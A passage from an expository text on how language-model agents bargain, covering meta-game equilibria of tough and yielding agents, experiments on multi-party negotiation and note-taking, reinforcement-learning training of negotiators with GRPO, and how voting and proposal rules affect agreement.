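They are equal when 7 − 7x = 5 − 2x, so x = 2/5, or 40%.

| Share of tough agents | Average for a tough agent | Average for a yielding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 3.0 |

When 40% of agents are tough, two tough agents meet in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairings, and those talks fail. Every other pairing shares the full 10 points, so the failures cause the entire drop in the average from 5 to 4.2 points per agent.

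Every principal in this example wants as many points as possible. The tough and soft strategies both survive because each does better when the other is common. Finding both kinds of agent in the same market therefore does not show that their principals have different goals. The 40% figure alone also does not show whether four agents in ten are always tough or every agent is tough four times in ten.

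To apply step 5 to this mixture, suppose a new agent can recognise its opponent, and it yields to tough agents and is tough with yielding ones. It averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4, above 4.2, so people switch to it. If the new agents split the points equally with one another, they eventually replace all the yielding agents. They then get 3 from tough agents and 5 from one another, as the yielding agents did. The tough share returns to 40% and everyone averages 4.2 again, so the new agent gives its principal an advantage only until others adopt it.

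Real models can differ as sharply as the two types in the example, which is a game of chicken. When Mammadli and colleagues had models play chicken, IBM's Granite 4.1 model with 8 billion parameters chose the daring move in 96% of rounds, while the versions with 3 and 30 billion never did. Averaged over all opponents, the two cautious models scored 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100, and the daring one scored 69.6. The table implies that this pool of ten models played more daringly than a pool at equilibrium would. If people chose models by these scores, the cautious ones would become more common until daring became advantageous again.

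A large competition between prompts supports part of the example. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for how much it stressed warmth and dominance. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made. The example also implies that tough agents should fail to reach a deal more often, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes. A prompt can stress dominance without making its agent refuse every concession, so the competition may have had few agents as rigid as the tough ones in the example.

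### What selection has to do

The 40% describes a market only if something moves people towards it. The usual model is the *replicator equation*, in which an agent's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less:

growth of agent i's share = xᵢ × (payoff of agent i − average payoff)

In the example, the tough share x grows at the rate x(1 − x)(2 − 5x), so it rises when it is below 40% and falls when it is above. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the equation to payoffs from actual games between language-model agents with different personas. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, letting the agents talk changed which mixtures were stable and drove one persona out of the population.

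The equation assumes that people can tell which agent earns more, but in practice they see few results. Each agent in Anthropic's office market made only five or six deals, whereas Mammadli and colleagues needed 150 runs per pairing. They also tested programs that chose a model in each of 300 rounds and learned from the payoffs. The best program used a simple statistical rule, but it still did worse than always sending the single best model.

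People also have to judge an agent by all its negotiations, including the failures. If they looked only at completed deals, a tough agent would always appear to earn 7 points and a yielding one between 3 and 5. Everyone would then switch to tough agents, and every negotiation would fail.

Random pairing matters as well. Suppose that 20% of pairings deliberately match agents of the same kind, perhaps because yielding agents seek each other out. The averages become

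tough: 0.8 × 7(1 − x) = 5.6 − 5.6x

yielding: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8(5 − 2x) = 5 − 1.6x

and they are equal at x = 15%. If more than two sevenths of pairings match like with like, tough agents disappear. A market in which agents can remember and avoid bad partners may therefore hold far fewer tough agents than random pairing predicts.

The payoffs must also stay the same while the shares change, but a model update or a new rule can alter every payoff. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran every match-up of six models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. All the models refused to cooperate in the plain one-round games. When the researchers added arrangements such as binding contracts and then applied the replicator equation, cooperation became more common, even though selection rewarded only individual payoffs.

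### From pairs to groups of five

A payoff table for pairs does not show what happens in a larger group, even when the agents are the same. In a five-party version of the example, all five must agree on how to divide 25 points. Five yielding agents get 5 each. One tough agent among four yielding ones gets more than 5 at their expense, but if two or more are tough, the talks fail.

The result depends on how much a lone tough agent can take. If it takes half a point from each of the others, it gets 7 and they get 4.5. The two strategies earn the same when

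7(1 − x)⁴ = 5(1 − x)⁴ + 4.5 × 4x(1 − x)³

which simplifies to 2(1 − x) = 18x, so x = 10%. If the tough agent takes 2 points from each, it gets 13 and they get 3, and the same calculation gives x = 40%.

| Game | Tough agents | Talks that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, tough agent takes 2 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| Five parties, tough agent takes 0.5 from each | 10% | 8% | 4.6 |
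| Five parties, tough agent takes 2 from each | 40% | 66% | 1.7 |

The last game has the same share of tough agents as the two-party game but fails four times as often. A group of five is much more likely than a pair to contain two tough agents, and the large payoff for being the only tough agent keeps agents trying to be tough.

In experiments with larger groups, the outcome also depended on the game. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents. More capable agents increased the total surplus but also took more from weaker ones. Unequal capability did less harm in negotiations over a treaty than in negotiations over dividing items or setting a shared budget. A forecast based on one of these games could therefore be wrong for another, even with the same agents.

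### Language models dividing items

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) built a meta-game from negotiations over items that each agent valued differently. They compared nine language-model variants with hand-written strategies and with programs that learned from rewards (reinforcement learning). They then found equilibria of the meta-game and judged the agents at those equilibria by regret, total value and envy.

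A division is *envy-free* if no party would rather have another's share. Suppose Ana values a book at 6 and a lamp at 4, while Ben values the book at 3 and the lamp at 7. If Ana gets the book and Ben gets the lamp, the total value is 13 and neither envies the other. If Ben gets both, the total falls to 10 and Ana envies Ben.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total value and fairness and were also the hardest to exploit, so cooperating well and competing well went together. A rigid strategy that the researchers call Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Giving in to such an opponent rewards people for sending one, while letting the talks collapse removes that reward but leaves the model with nothing. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced the models' blatant mistakes. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak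 evidence about current ones.

Judging agents at an equilibrium can rank them differently from averaging their scores over all opponents. A pushover added to the two-party example would give a tough agent all 10 points and split evenly with a yielding one. Averaged over one opponent of each kind, the tough agent gets (0 + 7 + 10)/3 = 5.7 points and the yielding one gets (3 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4.3, so toughness looks better. But against the equilibrium mixture of 40% tough agents, a pushover would earn only 3 points, compared with 4.2 for the others. Few principals would therefore keep sending pushovers, and without them toughness has no advantage.

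Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for trained programs that negotiate. When a game has several equilibria, they use the one that spreads its weight most evenly over the agents, because it rewards an agent for coping with many sensible opponents. To measure uncertainty, they repeatedly resample their trained programs at random, rebuild the payoff table and solve the game. If a small change in the sample changes the equilibrium, the forecast is fragile. Smithline and colleagues use the same kind of resampling.

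*GLEE* (2024), an earlier study of two-party games, also suggests that no agent is best for every group. It found no model that gave the most efficient and the fairest results against all the others. Giving both sides the same model neither helped nor harmed efficiency or fairness on average, so the results depend on which models are paired, not simply on whether they differ.

### Five agents and fifteen turns

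A payoff table is of little use if the test's set-up prevents almost every group from agreeing. Sandro Andric's *Diversity Without Fidelity* gives an extreme example from about 1,150 runs in 2026. Andric asked whether language models can stand in for people in simulated negotiations. To do so, the models should hesitate, concede late and sometimes fail to agree.

In each of three scenarios, five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns. Two scenarios concerned limits on trading by banks, with the industry divided in one and united in the other, and the third concerned emergency electricity cuts. On each turn, one agent saw its own goals in order of priority, the points it could not concede and the last five public turns. It then chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gave a short reason. If issues remained open at the end, a public authority decided them.

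All five agents in a run used the same model, so these groups were mixed only in their roles and interests. The table shows how many of 45 runs, 15 in each scenario, ended in agreement.

| Model | No notes | Reasoning mode, no notes | Agents' own structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | No such mode | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

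Without notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. Turning on the models' private reasoning made no difference. When Andric later repeated the 45 DeepSeek reasoning runs with a higher output limit, still without notes, two ended in agreement.

The agents had no score tables and signed no contract, so agreement here means a label that a program gave each run based on its last ten moves. The program recorded a compromise if at least three of those moves were concessions, made by at least two agents. It recorded a consensus if at least eight were concessions or support and the latest round contained nothing else. Every other run went to the authority, unless an agent had walked out.

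This rule can count a compromise when two agents concede and the other three keep objecting. It can also miss a deal if the agents' proposals converge while they keep choosing "counter". Andric checked for missed deals in the 15 electricity runs where DeepSeek used reasoning. In each, some party was still rejecting another's core demand in the final turns, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. The figures are therefore good evidence of whether agents stopped resisting, but weaker evidence of whether all five would have accepted the same text.

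### Why varied moves led to the same ending

None of those 15 DeepSeek runs ended in agreement, even though the agents did shift their positions. Each run followed a different sequence of moves, and in 14 of them at least one agent moved from resisting to supporting or conceding.

Andric measured variety by the *entropy* of the moves in a run, scaled from 0 (all moves of one type) to 1 (all five types used equally often). In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek scored 0.54, within the range of 0.38 to 0.63 for groups with notes, while GPT-5.2 scored 0 because it only countered. Someone who checked only for variety would have approved DeepSeek as a realistic negotiator.

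The explanation lies in how moves add up to an outcome. DeepSeek's agents offered support 41 times in those 15 runs, but they conceded only 8 times in about 210 valid moves, or roughly 4%. A compromise needs three concessions in the last ten moves. If each move is a concession with the same probability, independently of the others, the chance of at least three is:

| Chance that a move is a concession | Chance of three or more in ten moves |
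|---|---|
| 4% | 0.6% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 30% | 62% |

When only 4% of their moves are concessions, the agents almost never reach a compromise, however much their other moves vary. A small increase in concessions would barely change the results until it brought the group close to the threshold. Voting rules have the same effect. If a deal needs four votes out of five, it fails with three supporters just as it does with none.

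### Who writes the notes

The notes that made such a difference were short and hidden from the other agents. Before each move, an agent filled in five fields: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, its assessment of the other parties, and the issues still open. Each new set of notes replaced the last.

Andric tested several simpler explanations for the effect. Agents given the same amount of room to write, but no notes, reached no agreements in 90 runs. They also reached none with three other five-part notebooks that did not track the bargaining itself, or with free private reflection, where Gemini agents countered on 209 of 225 turns. The word "concessions" in the notes could have nudged agents to choose the move called "concede", but all ten runs still ended in compromise after Andric removed that vocabulary.

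Ready-made notes did not help either. A program gave Gemini agents a summary of which parties had softened their positions and how many turns remained. All 15 runs failed, and every agent made a counteroffer on every turn. Andric concludes that the agents have to write the notes themselves, perhaps because writing them makes progress easier to recognise.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test showed. The ready-made summary lacked some of the content of the agents' own notes, such as the assessment of the other parties and the list of open issues. In a group where nobody has softened, every agent also learns this from the summary, which gives it little reason to concede. A stricter test would give one agent's notes, unchanged, to another copy in the same position. If the copy still refused to concede, the act of writing would be the likely cause.

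Notes do not always help. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), an earlier study, found that agents in two-party negotiations agreed most often when they could not see their old notes while writing a new one. When they wrote messages, seeing all their notes was worse than seeing only the latest. The old notes may have confused them, and Andric's agents avoided this by replacing their notes every turn. The study also found that GPT-4's agreement rate rose by almost 50% when agents could see which round they were in. Andric's agents always knew the turn number, so a missing deadline cannot explain why they failed.

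The agents with notes may have agreed too readily to represent people. Gemini groups reached agreement in 43 of 45 runs, nearly all by compromise. U.S. agencies sometimes negotiate a regulation with the affected parties, and Andric cites research finding that these talks reach full consensus about a third of the time. Neither version of the Gemini agents comes near that rate.

### Was holding out rational?

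Refusing to concede might have been the sensible choice. The authority would settle anything left open, and the agents faced no penalty for failing to agree. They also read in their prompts that the authority would decide "based on positions taken", so an agent could reasonably infer that conceding would weaken its position in the final ruling.

Andric uses programs that follow simple bargaining strategies and contain no language model. The programs played the first banking scenario 15 times per strategy under the same rules.

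| Strategy of the five parties | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Concede more often as time runs out | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random moves | 13 |
| Support a deal once others have softened enough | 7 |
| Concede only after someone else has | 0 |
| Never concede | 0 |

The first strategy concedes on turn t of T with probability (t/T)^β, where β sets how late the concessions come. With β = 2, the chance is 4% on turn 3, 36% on turn 9 and 100% on turn 15. The programs that waited for someone else to concede failed because each was waiting for the others.

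These results prove that the rules allowed agreement, but not that conceding was in any party's interest, because the programs conceded whether or not it benefited them. The scenarios assign no value to a negotiated deal or to the authority's ruling, so nobody can calculate which was better for a given party.

Andric also argues that rational holdouts would produce flat, repetitive talks, and DeepSeek's talks were not like that. But a shrewd holdout might give way on small points and refuse on the one that matters, and GPT-5.2's talks were as flat as the objection predicts. The effect of the notes is a better reply, because the authority and the deadline were the same with and without notes and so cannot by themselves explain why one group agreed and the other did not. The rules may still have made refusal an attractive default that only some agents overcame. An experimenter could test this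 by giving the authority's ruling a known value and making it worse step by step. Agents that hold out for rational reasons should start to concede once the ruling becomes worse than the deals on offer.

### What a forecast needs

A forecast for a mixed group has to come from runs with that mixture, because results from uniform groups can overstate or understate how often it will fail to agree. In the two-party example, yielding agents never fail among themselves and tough agents always do, so simple averaging predicts that a market with 40% tough agents will fail 40% of the time. The true figure is 16% in that example and 66% in the five-party game with the larger prize. In Andric's programs, the four strategies that sometimes conceded led to an average of 8.5 agreements in 15 runs when all five parties used the same one, but 13 when the parties used a mixture of the four. A party that concedes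 on its own initiative can prompt concessions from parties that are waiting for someone else to move first. The same will be true of language models with different habits of concession, so testing each model against copies of itself is not enough.

The test must also copy the protocol, meaning the rules and the information that agents receive. Liang and Xu's two-party supply talks nearly always ended in agreement, Gemini groups in Sarker and colleagues' five-party game agreed about half the time or less, and Andric's groups without notes almost never agreed. These studies differ in their models and in what counts as agreement, so the gaps do not measure the effect of the rules alone, but they do show that language-model agents have no general agreement rate. A description of a test should state what the parties disclose to one another and whether agents keep notes, just as it names the models.

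Fifteen runs can reveal a very large effect but not a modest one. If all n runs end the same way, the lower limit of a common 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about

n / (n + 3.84)

Fifteen failures in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of 80%, and 135 in a row are compatible with a rate of 97%. To tell whether talks will fail 5% or 10% of the time, a principal needs hundreds of runs with the actual group.

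Finally, a forecast should give each possible outcome and its probability. At the 40% equilibrium in the two-party example, both kinds of agent average 4.2 points. A principal with a yielding agent gets 5 points in 60% of negotiations and 3 in the rest. A principal with a tough agent gets 7 points in 60% of negotiations and nothing in the rest.

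## Training agents on bargaining rewards

In Anthropic's book swap, the model mattered more than the instructions. This gives a principal a reason to consider training an agent, which changes the model itself, instead of rewriting its prompt. The agent plays many negotiations, and a program or another model gives each result a number called a *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that behaviour that led to higher rewards becomes more likely. Whoever trains the agent has to decide what counts as a good result, but doesn't have to describe good tactics.

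### How a reward changes an agent

A single reward is hard to interpret. A buyer that gets 30% of the surplus has done badly against a generous seller and well against a stubborn one. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) deals with this by having the agent play the same negotiation several times and comparing the results. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

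Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 and the seller's cost is $60. The reward is the buyer's share of the $40 surplus, or zero if the talks fail. Four attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deal at $70 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| 2 | Deal at $80 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 3 | Deal at $90 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 4 | No deal | 0 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. Training makes the messages and offers from attempts 1 and 2 more likely and those from attempts 3 and 4 less likely. This includes attempt 3, even though $90 was a profitable price, because the agent did better in other attempts. Everything the agent wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces a clumsy remark in attempt 1. If all four attempts had ended at the same price, every advantage would be zero and the agent would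 learn nothing.

### Five models in 15,000 negotiations

Before training any agents, Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament to see which tactics were associated with good results. Five models from 2025 negotiated as both buyer and seller, against one another and against copies of themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 two-party negotiations. Only 400 of the 600 items had a price that would benefit both sides, and the table covers those 400.

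| Model | Buyer's share in completed deals | Buyer's share, failed talks as zero | Seller's share in completed deals | Seller's share, failed talks as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

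As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. With a cost of $100, its first three prices would be $304, $192 and $141. A seller that opened at $205 and gave up 43% per round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, would ask for $205, $160 and $134. A buyer facing o3 sees much larger concessions but a higher price each time, which may be how o3 combined high prices with a 95.6% agreement rate.

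Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but failed most often to reach a deal, succeeding in 86.4% of its negotiations compared with 98.0% for o3. The five models in the tournament differ in many other ways, so these results do not prove that a model would gain by copying o3's tactics.

Some of o3's pressure worked only because other models made mistakes. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sellers still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers did so in 9.5%.

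This tournament is almost certainly the Yale research that the university publicised on 5 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports the same numbers of negotiations and models, and four of the tournament's five researchers work at Yale, but the article does not name the study or the models. If they are the same study, the article's "five leading AI models" are from 2025, and the ranking is poor evidence about which model bargains best now.

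### Imitation followed by rewards

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open-weight models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then used GRPO to train them against GPT-4.1 in groups of eight attempts. They tested the models after each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

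| Measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share in completed deals | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share in completed deals | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's agreement rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's agreement rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's deals when no price could benefit both | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
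| 8B seller's deals when no price could benefit both | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation training roughly doubled the agents' share of the surplus in most conditions, but it usually led them to reach fewer deals. GRPO then reversed both effects, so the finished agents bargained much like the untrained ones.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the agents' acceptance of bad deals to the reward. An agent earned zero for surplus whether it walked away or accepted a loss, so accepting a losing deal carried no penalty. In the four-attempt example, a deal at $110 would count the same as no deal. This explanation is consistent with the behavior of the 8B sellers, which learned to refuse bad deals through imitation and then stopped refusing them.

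A reward of zero for failure does not explain the 8B buyer's results, because when a profitable deal exists, that reward still favours the agent with the highest average gain. After imitation, the buyer reached a deal with GPT-4.1 in 69.8% of negotiations and took 40.8% of the surplus in those deals, an average of 28.5% across all negotiations when failures count as zero. After GRPO, it took 20.4% in completed deals, so its average gain, which training was supposed to raise, would have fallen even if every negotiation had succeeded. One possible reason is that surplus accounted for only 1 of the 2.5 reward points available. The rest rewarded valid commands and consistent offers, and an agent could gain more there than it lost on price.

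The 14B seller, by contrast, earned more by closing more deals. It averaged at most about a third of the surplus after imitation, because so many talks failed, and about 40% after GRPO.

Rewards can also make an agent tougher. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters in two-party talks, without an imitation stage. Their reward was

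(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

with zero for no deal and −1 for offering more than the budget. A purchase that cost more than the buyer could afford therefore scored worse than walking away.

Before training, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. It then learned to open very low, and between the 12th and 20th rounds of training many talks ended in deadlock because it had no good way to defend such offers. Once it learned to support them with persuasive arguments, deals became more frequent again. Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer captured more surplus than models over ten times its size and did well against stronger and openly hostile sellers it had not trained with. The study differs from that of Bergemann and colleagues in model size, opponent and starting point, so the penalty for bad deals is only one possible reason for the better result.

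### Screening three buyers or pressing one

A seller with several possible customers also has to decide whom to bargain with. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller to deal with three buyers in private channels. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. A sale needed only one buyer's consent, so the game has competition among several parties but no vote or coalition.

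The three buyers could pay 40–55%, 65–80% and 100–115% of the list price. The seller did not know which buyer had which budget, and all three opened at 25–30% of the list price. The seller's reward was its profit divided by the profit it would make at the list price, capped at 1. It received 0 if talks failed and −1 if it offered or accepted a price below cost. The researchers used groups of eight attempts, but with the CISPO update rule instead of GRPO's.

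The seller, which started as an ordinary Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, learned to bargain in stages over 72 training updates. By the 12th update, it had almost stopped offering prices below cost. Until about the 30th, it closed more deals by concentrating on fewer buyers, but at prices barely above cost. It then learned to find the richest buyer, whose share of its deals rose from 56% to 97%.

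In one test, the item had a list price of $34.99 and cost the seller $18.75. The untrained seller wrote to one buyer and accepted $19.00. The trained seller quoted the list price to all three buyers. Two barely changed their bids, but the third raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

Repeating the list price tests which buyer is richest, because only that buyer can offer more than 80% of it. Selling to the richest buyer also creates more surplus. In this example, the richest buyer had a budget of $38.37 and the next richest $25.83, so the surplus was $19.62 instead of $7.08. At a price of $32.50, the buyer kept $5.87 of it. A self-interested seller that screens buyers well can therefore leave its customer with a gain, even though the reward counts only the seller's profit.

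The researchers compared the trained seller with 12 others, including GPT-5.1 with a high level of reasoning. They also ran a harder test with five buyers, nine messages, freely chosen opening bids and budgets drawn at random between 40% and 115% of the list price.

| Seller | Buyers | Share of possible profit in completed deals | Agreement rate | Deals with the richest buyer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
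| Trained | 3 | 70.0% | 82.8% | 99.5% | 0.580 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 18.1% | 68.0% | 38.2% | 0.123 |
| Untrained | 3 | 4.8% | 35.5% | 57.1% | −0.151 |
| Trained | 5 | 77.0% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.540 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 42.1% | 95.1% | 46.5% | 0.400 |
| Untrained | 5 | 18.6% | 73.7% | 56.4% | 0.059 |

GPT-5.1 contacted nearly every buyer in the three-buyer game but did not use the information it collected, and it sold to the richest buyer only slightly more often than a random choice would. The message limit cannot explain this, because a seller can write once to each buyer, twice more to the best one, and still have two messages left. The game therefore tests whether a seller's strategy includes both screening the buyers and pressing the best one. The researchers would need a tighter limit to see which of the two a seller would give up.

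The five-buyer results suggest that the seller's tactics partly fit the market it trained in. During training, one buyer could always pay the list price. With random budgets, each buyer has a 20% chance of being able to, so the chance that at least one of five can is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The trained seller failed to sell in 29% of these games, close to the roughly one-third expected of a seller that insisted on a price near list. The tactic that found the richest buyer in training may have made it hold out for such a price even when no buyer could pay it, though other causes could produce the same figure. It still earned the highest average reward of all the sellers. The failed sales hurt buyers who would have paid more than the seller's cost but got nothing.

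### Rewarding the agreement

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) rewarded what two agents produced together. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns, with opposing goals such as cutting costs and maximising quality. During each update, one copy learned while the other stayed fixed. If GPT-4o-mini judged that they had agreed, the learning copy wrote up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, the power to act and the capacity to keep growing. Talks that ended without agreement scored zero.

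Training with GRPO raised the agreement rate from about 91% to 97% and cut the average number of rounds from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's solutions better at resolving the conflict in 63% of comparisons with the untrained model, counting only comparisons where its verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. A model trained on the same kind of score without negotiating did worse than the untrained model on this measure, winning only 42% of comparisons, but it did better than the negotiating model on open-ended questions.

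The reward is based on the judge's assessment of the joint solution and doesn't count either side's interests separately. The agents have no score tables or acceptance thresholds, so nobody can check whether one of them gave up too much. The reward also discourages holding out. Suppose seven of eight attempts end in solutions worth 4 points and one fails. The failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38, even if the failed attempt was the only one in which an agent defended something important. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

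### Rewarding what buyers like

Profit is also an incomplete measure of what a principal wants. A buyer may prefer the right camera at a fair price to the wrong one at a bargain. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* scores two-party negotiations with a formula for the buyer:

MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × price reduction + 1.10 × match with the desired item

The price reduction is how far the buyer lowered the seller's opening price, as a fraction of the gap between that price and the seller's cost. The researchers chose the weights to fit the judgements of 180 people who compared pairs of negotiations. The formula predicted those judgements better than profit alone did.

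In this study, the researchers put MERIT in the prompt as feedback rather than using it as a reinforcement-learning reward. They separately trained a model to imitate negotiations that people preferred. The table shows how a gpt-oss-20b buyer did against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller.

| Method | MERIT, one product | Agreement, one product | MERIT, several products | Agreement, several products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
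| Ordinary reasoning prompt | 1.325 | 89.3% | 0.986 | 65.3% |
| MERIT feedback in the prompt | 1.413 | 91.3% | 1.410 | 86.6% |
| Imitation of preferred negotiations | 1.332 | 89.6% | 1.459 | 93.1% |

Both methods helped most when the buyer had several products to choose from. With only one product, imitation added almost nothing and the prompt did better, so training is not always worth the extra work.

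The formula omits the seller's interests and rewards a lower price twice, through the buyer's surplus share and through the price reduction. Suppose the buyer would pay $500, the seller's cost is $350 and its opening price is $550. A price of $450 gives the buyer a surplus share of 0.33 and a price reduction of 0.50. At $400 these rise to 0.67 and 0.75, and MERIT rises by 0.56, with no deduction for the $50 the seller loses. A higher agreement rate can also benefit sellers, but only as a side effect.

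### More alike or more varied

Training makes a single agent more predictable. The seller facing several buyers chose the richest one in 57% of its deals before training and in nearly all of them afterward. Training on the collective reward also narrowed the range of scores. The worst score in a group of attempts rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the best approached the maximum of 5. The narrowing therefore does not depend on self-interest, because any reward that favours the best attempts in a group will make the others rarer.

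Agents trained separately on the same self-interested reward could still learn very different strategies, because the best tactic depends on the opponent. In the two-party example with tough and yielding agents, an agent trained only against yielding opponents will learn to be tough, which earns 7 points instead of 5. An agent trained only against tough opponents will learn to yield, which earns 3 points instead of nothing.

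If ten companies all trained their agents against the same yielding model, they would get ten tough agents. Each would average 7 points in its company's tests and 0 against the other nine. Training against a varied set of opponents would not necessarily prevent this. If 30% of the opponents were tough, a tough agent would average 4.9 points and a yielding one 4.4, so all ten companies would still end up with tough agents. To avoid this, they would have to add the newly trained agents to the set and train again, moving towards an equilibrium of the meta-game, or train agents that can recognise whom they face.

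The tests with new opponents only partly answer this objection. Imitation helped Bergemann and colleagues' agents against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, neither of which had produced the demonstrations. Against o3-mini, the 8B buyer's share on the cheapest fifth of items rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, which suggests that it had learned to scale its offers to the item's value. GRPO produced almost no gain, so there was little to transfer. After GRPO, the 8B sellers made loss-making deals more often with o3-mini (6.5%) than with GPT-4.1 (4.0%), but the difference could be due to chance.

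The multi-buyer seller faced buyers that had also been trained to maximize their own surplus, which made for a harder test than ordinary chatbots would. But even the varied buyers in the five-buyer test were three versions of one model, saved at different points in a single training run. Anantaprayoon and colleagues likewise warn that an agent practising with copies of itself may see too few strategies.

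None of these studies put a trained agent in a group where several parties must accept the same deal. An experimenter could train copies of one model on the same reward but against different opponents, then have them play together in a voting game such as the five-party one. If the copies made similar opening offers and concessions, the reward would be the main influence on their strategies. If they differed, training opponents would be another source of differences between models, and a principal would need to know which opponents each agent had trained against before predicting how the group will bargain.

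## Rules and norms that move a group towards agreement

A principal can train only its own agent, but a group can change the rules all the agents bargain under. It can change how many parties must accept a deal, who proposes it, what an agent must read before it acts, and which messages a program will pass on. Which change helps depends on what is preventing agreement.

### How many must agree and who proposes

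The number of votes a deal needs has a large effect on whether it passes, even if no agent changes its behaviour. Suppose each of five parties has an 80% chance of accepting a deal, independently of the others.

| Votes needed | Chance that the deal passes |
|---|---|
| Five | 33% |
| Four | 74% |
| Three | 94% |

Requiring fewer votes makes agreement more likely because the group can ignore some of its members, including those with good reasons to object. In the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues, the deals that one hard bargainer and the blocker voted down together would have passed under a three-vote rule. But that rule would also let three parties impose a deal that leaves another honest party worse off than no deal. Agents that knew this would probably make different offers.

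Who has the right to propose also affects agreements. In the six-party game of Abdelnabi and colleagues, a greedy company did the most damage because it always made the final proposal. A group could give the final proposal to someone with no stake in the terms, such as the mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested, and leave each party free to refuse.

### One agent for everyone or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measures how much a group loses when its members are represented separately, by giving the same users either one agent each or a single coordinator that serves them all. Two of the researchers did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and the third works there. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models. The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another.

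| What the users shared | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A software release | Value of changes released, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
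| A group meal or trip | Orders that respected one user's special request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Each of these agents received an ordinary request from its user, not an instruction to act in its own interest, and the requests competed for something scarce. The losses therefore come from dividing the work among representatives, and agents told to maximise their own benefit might lose more. The measures also describe the group's result, so a group can score well even if one user got nothing.

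### A budget that nobody divided

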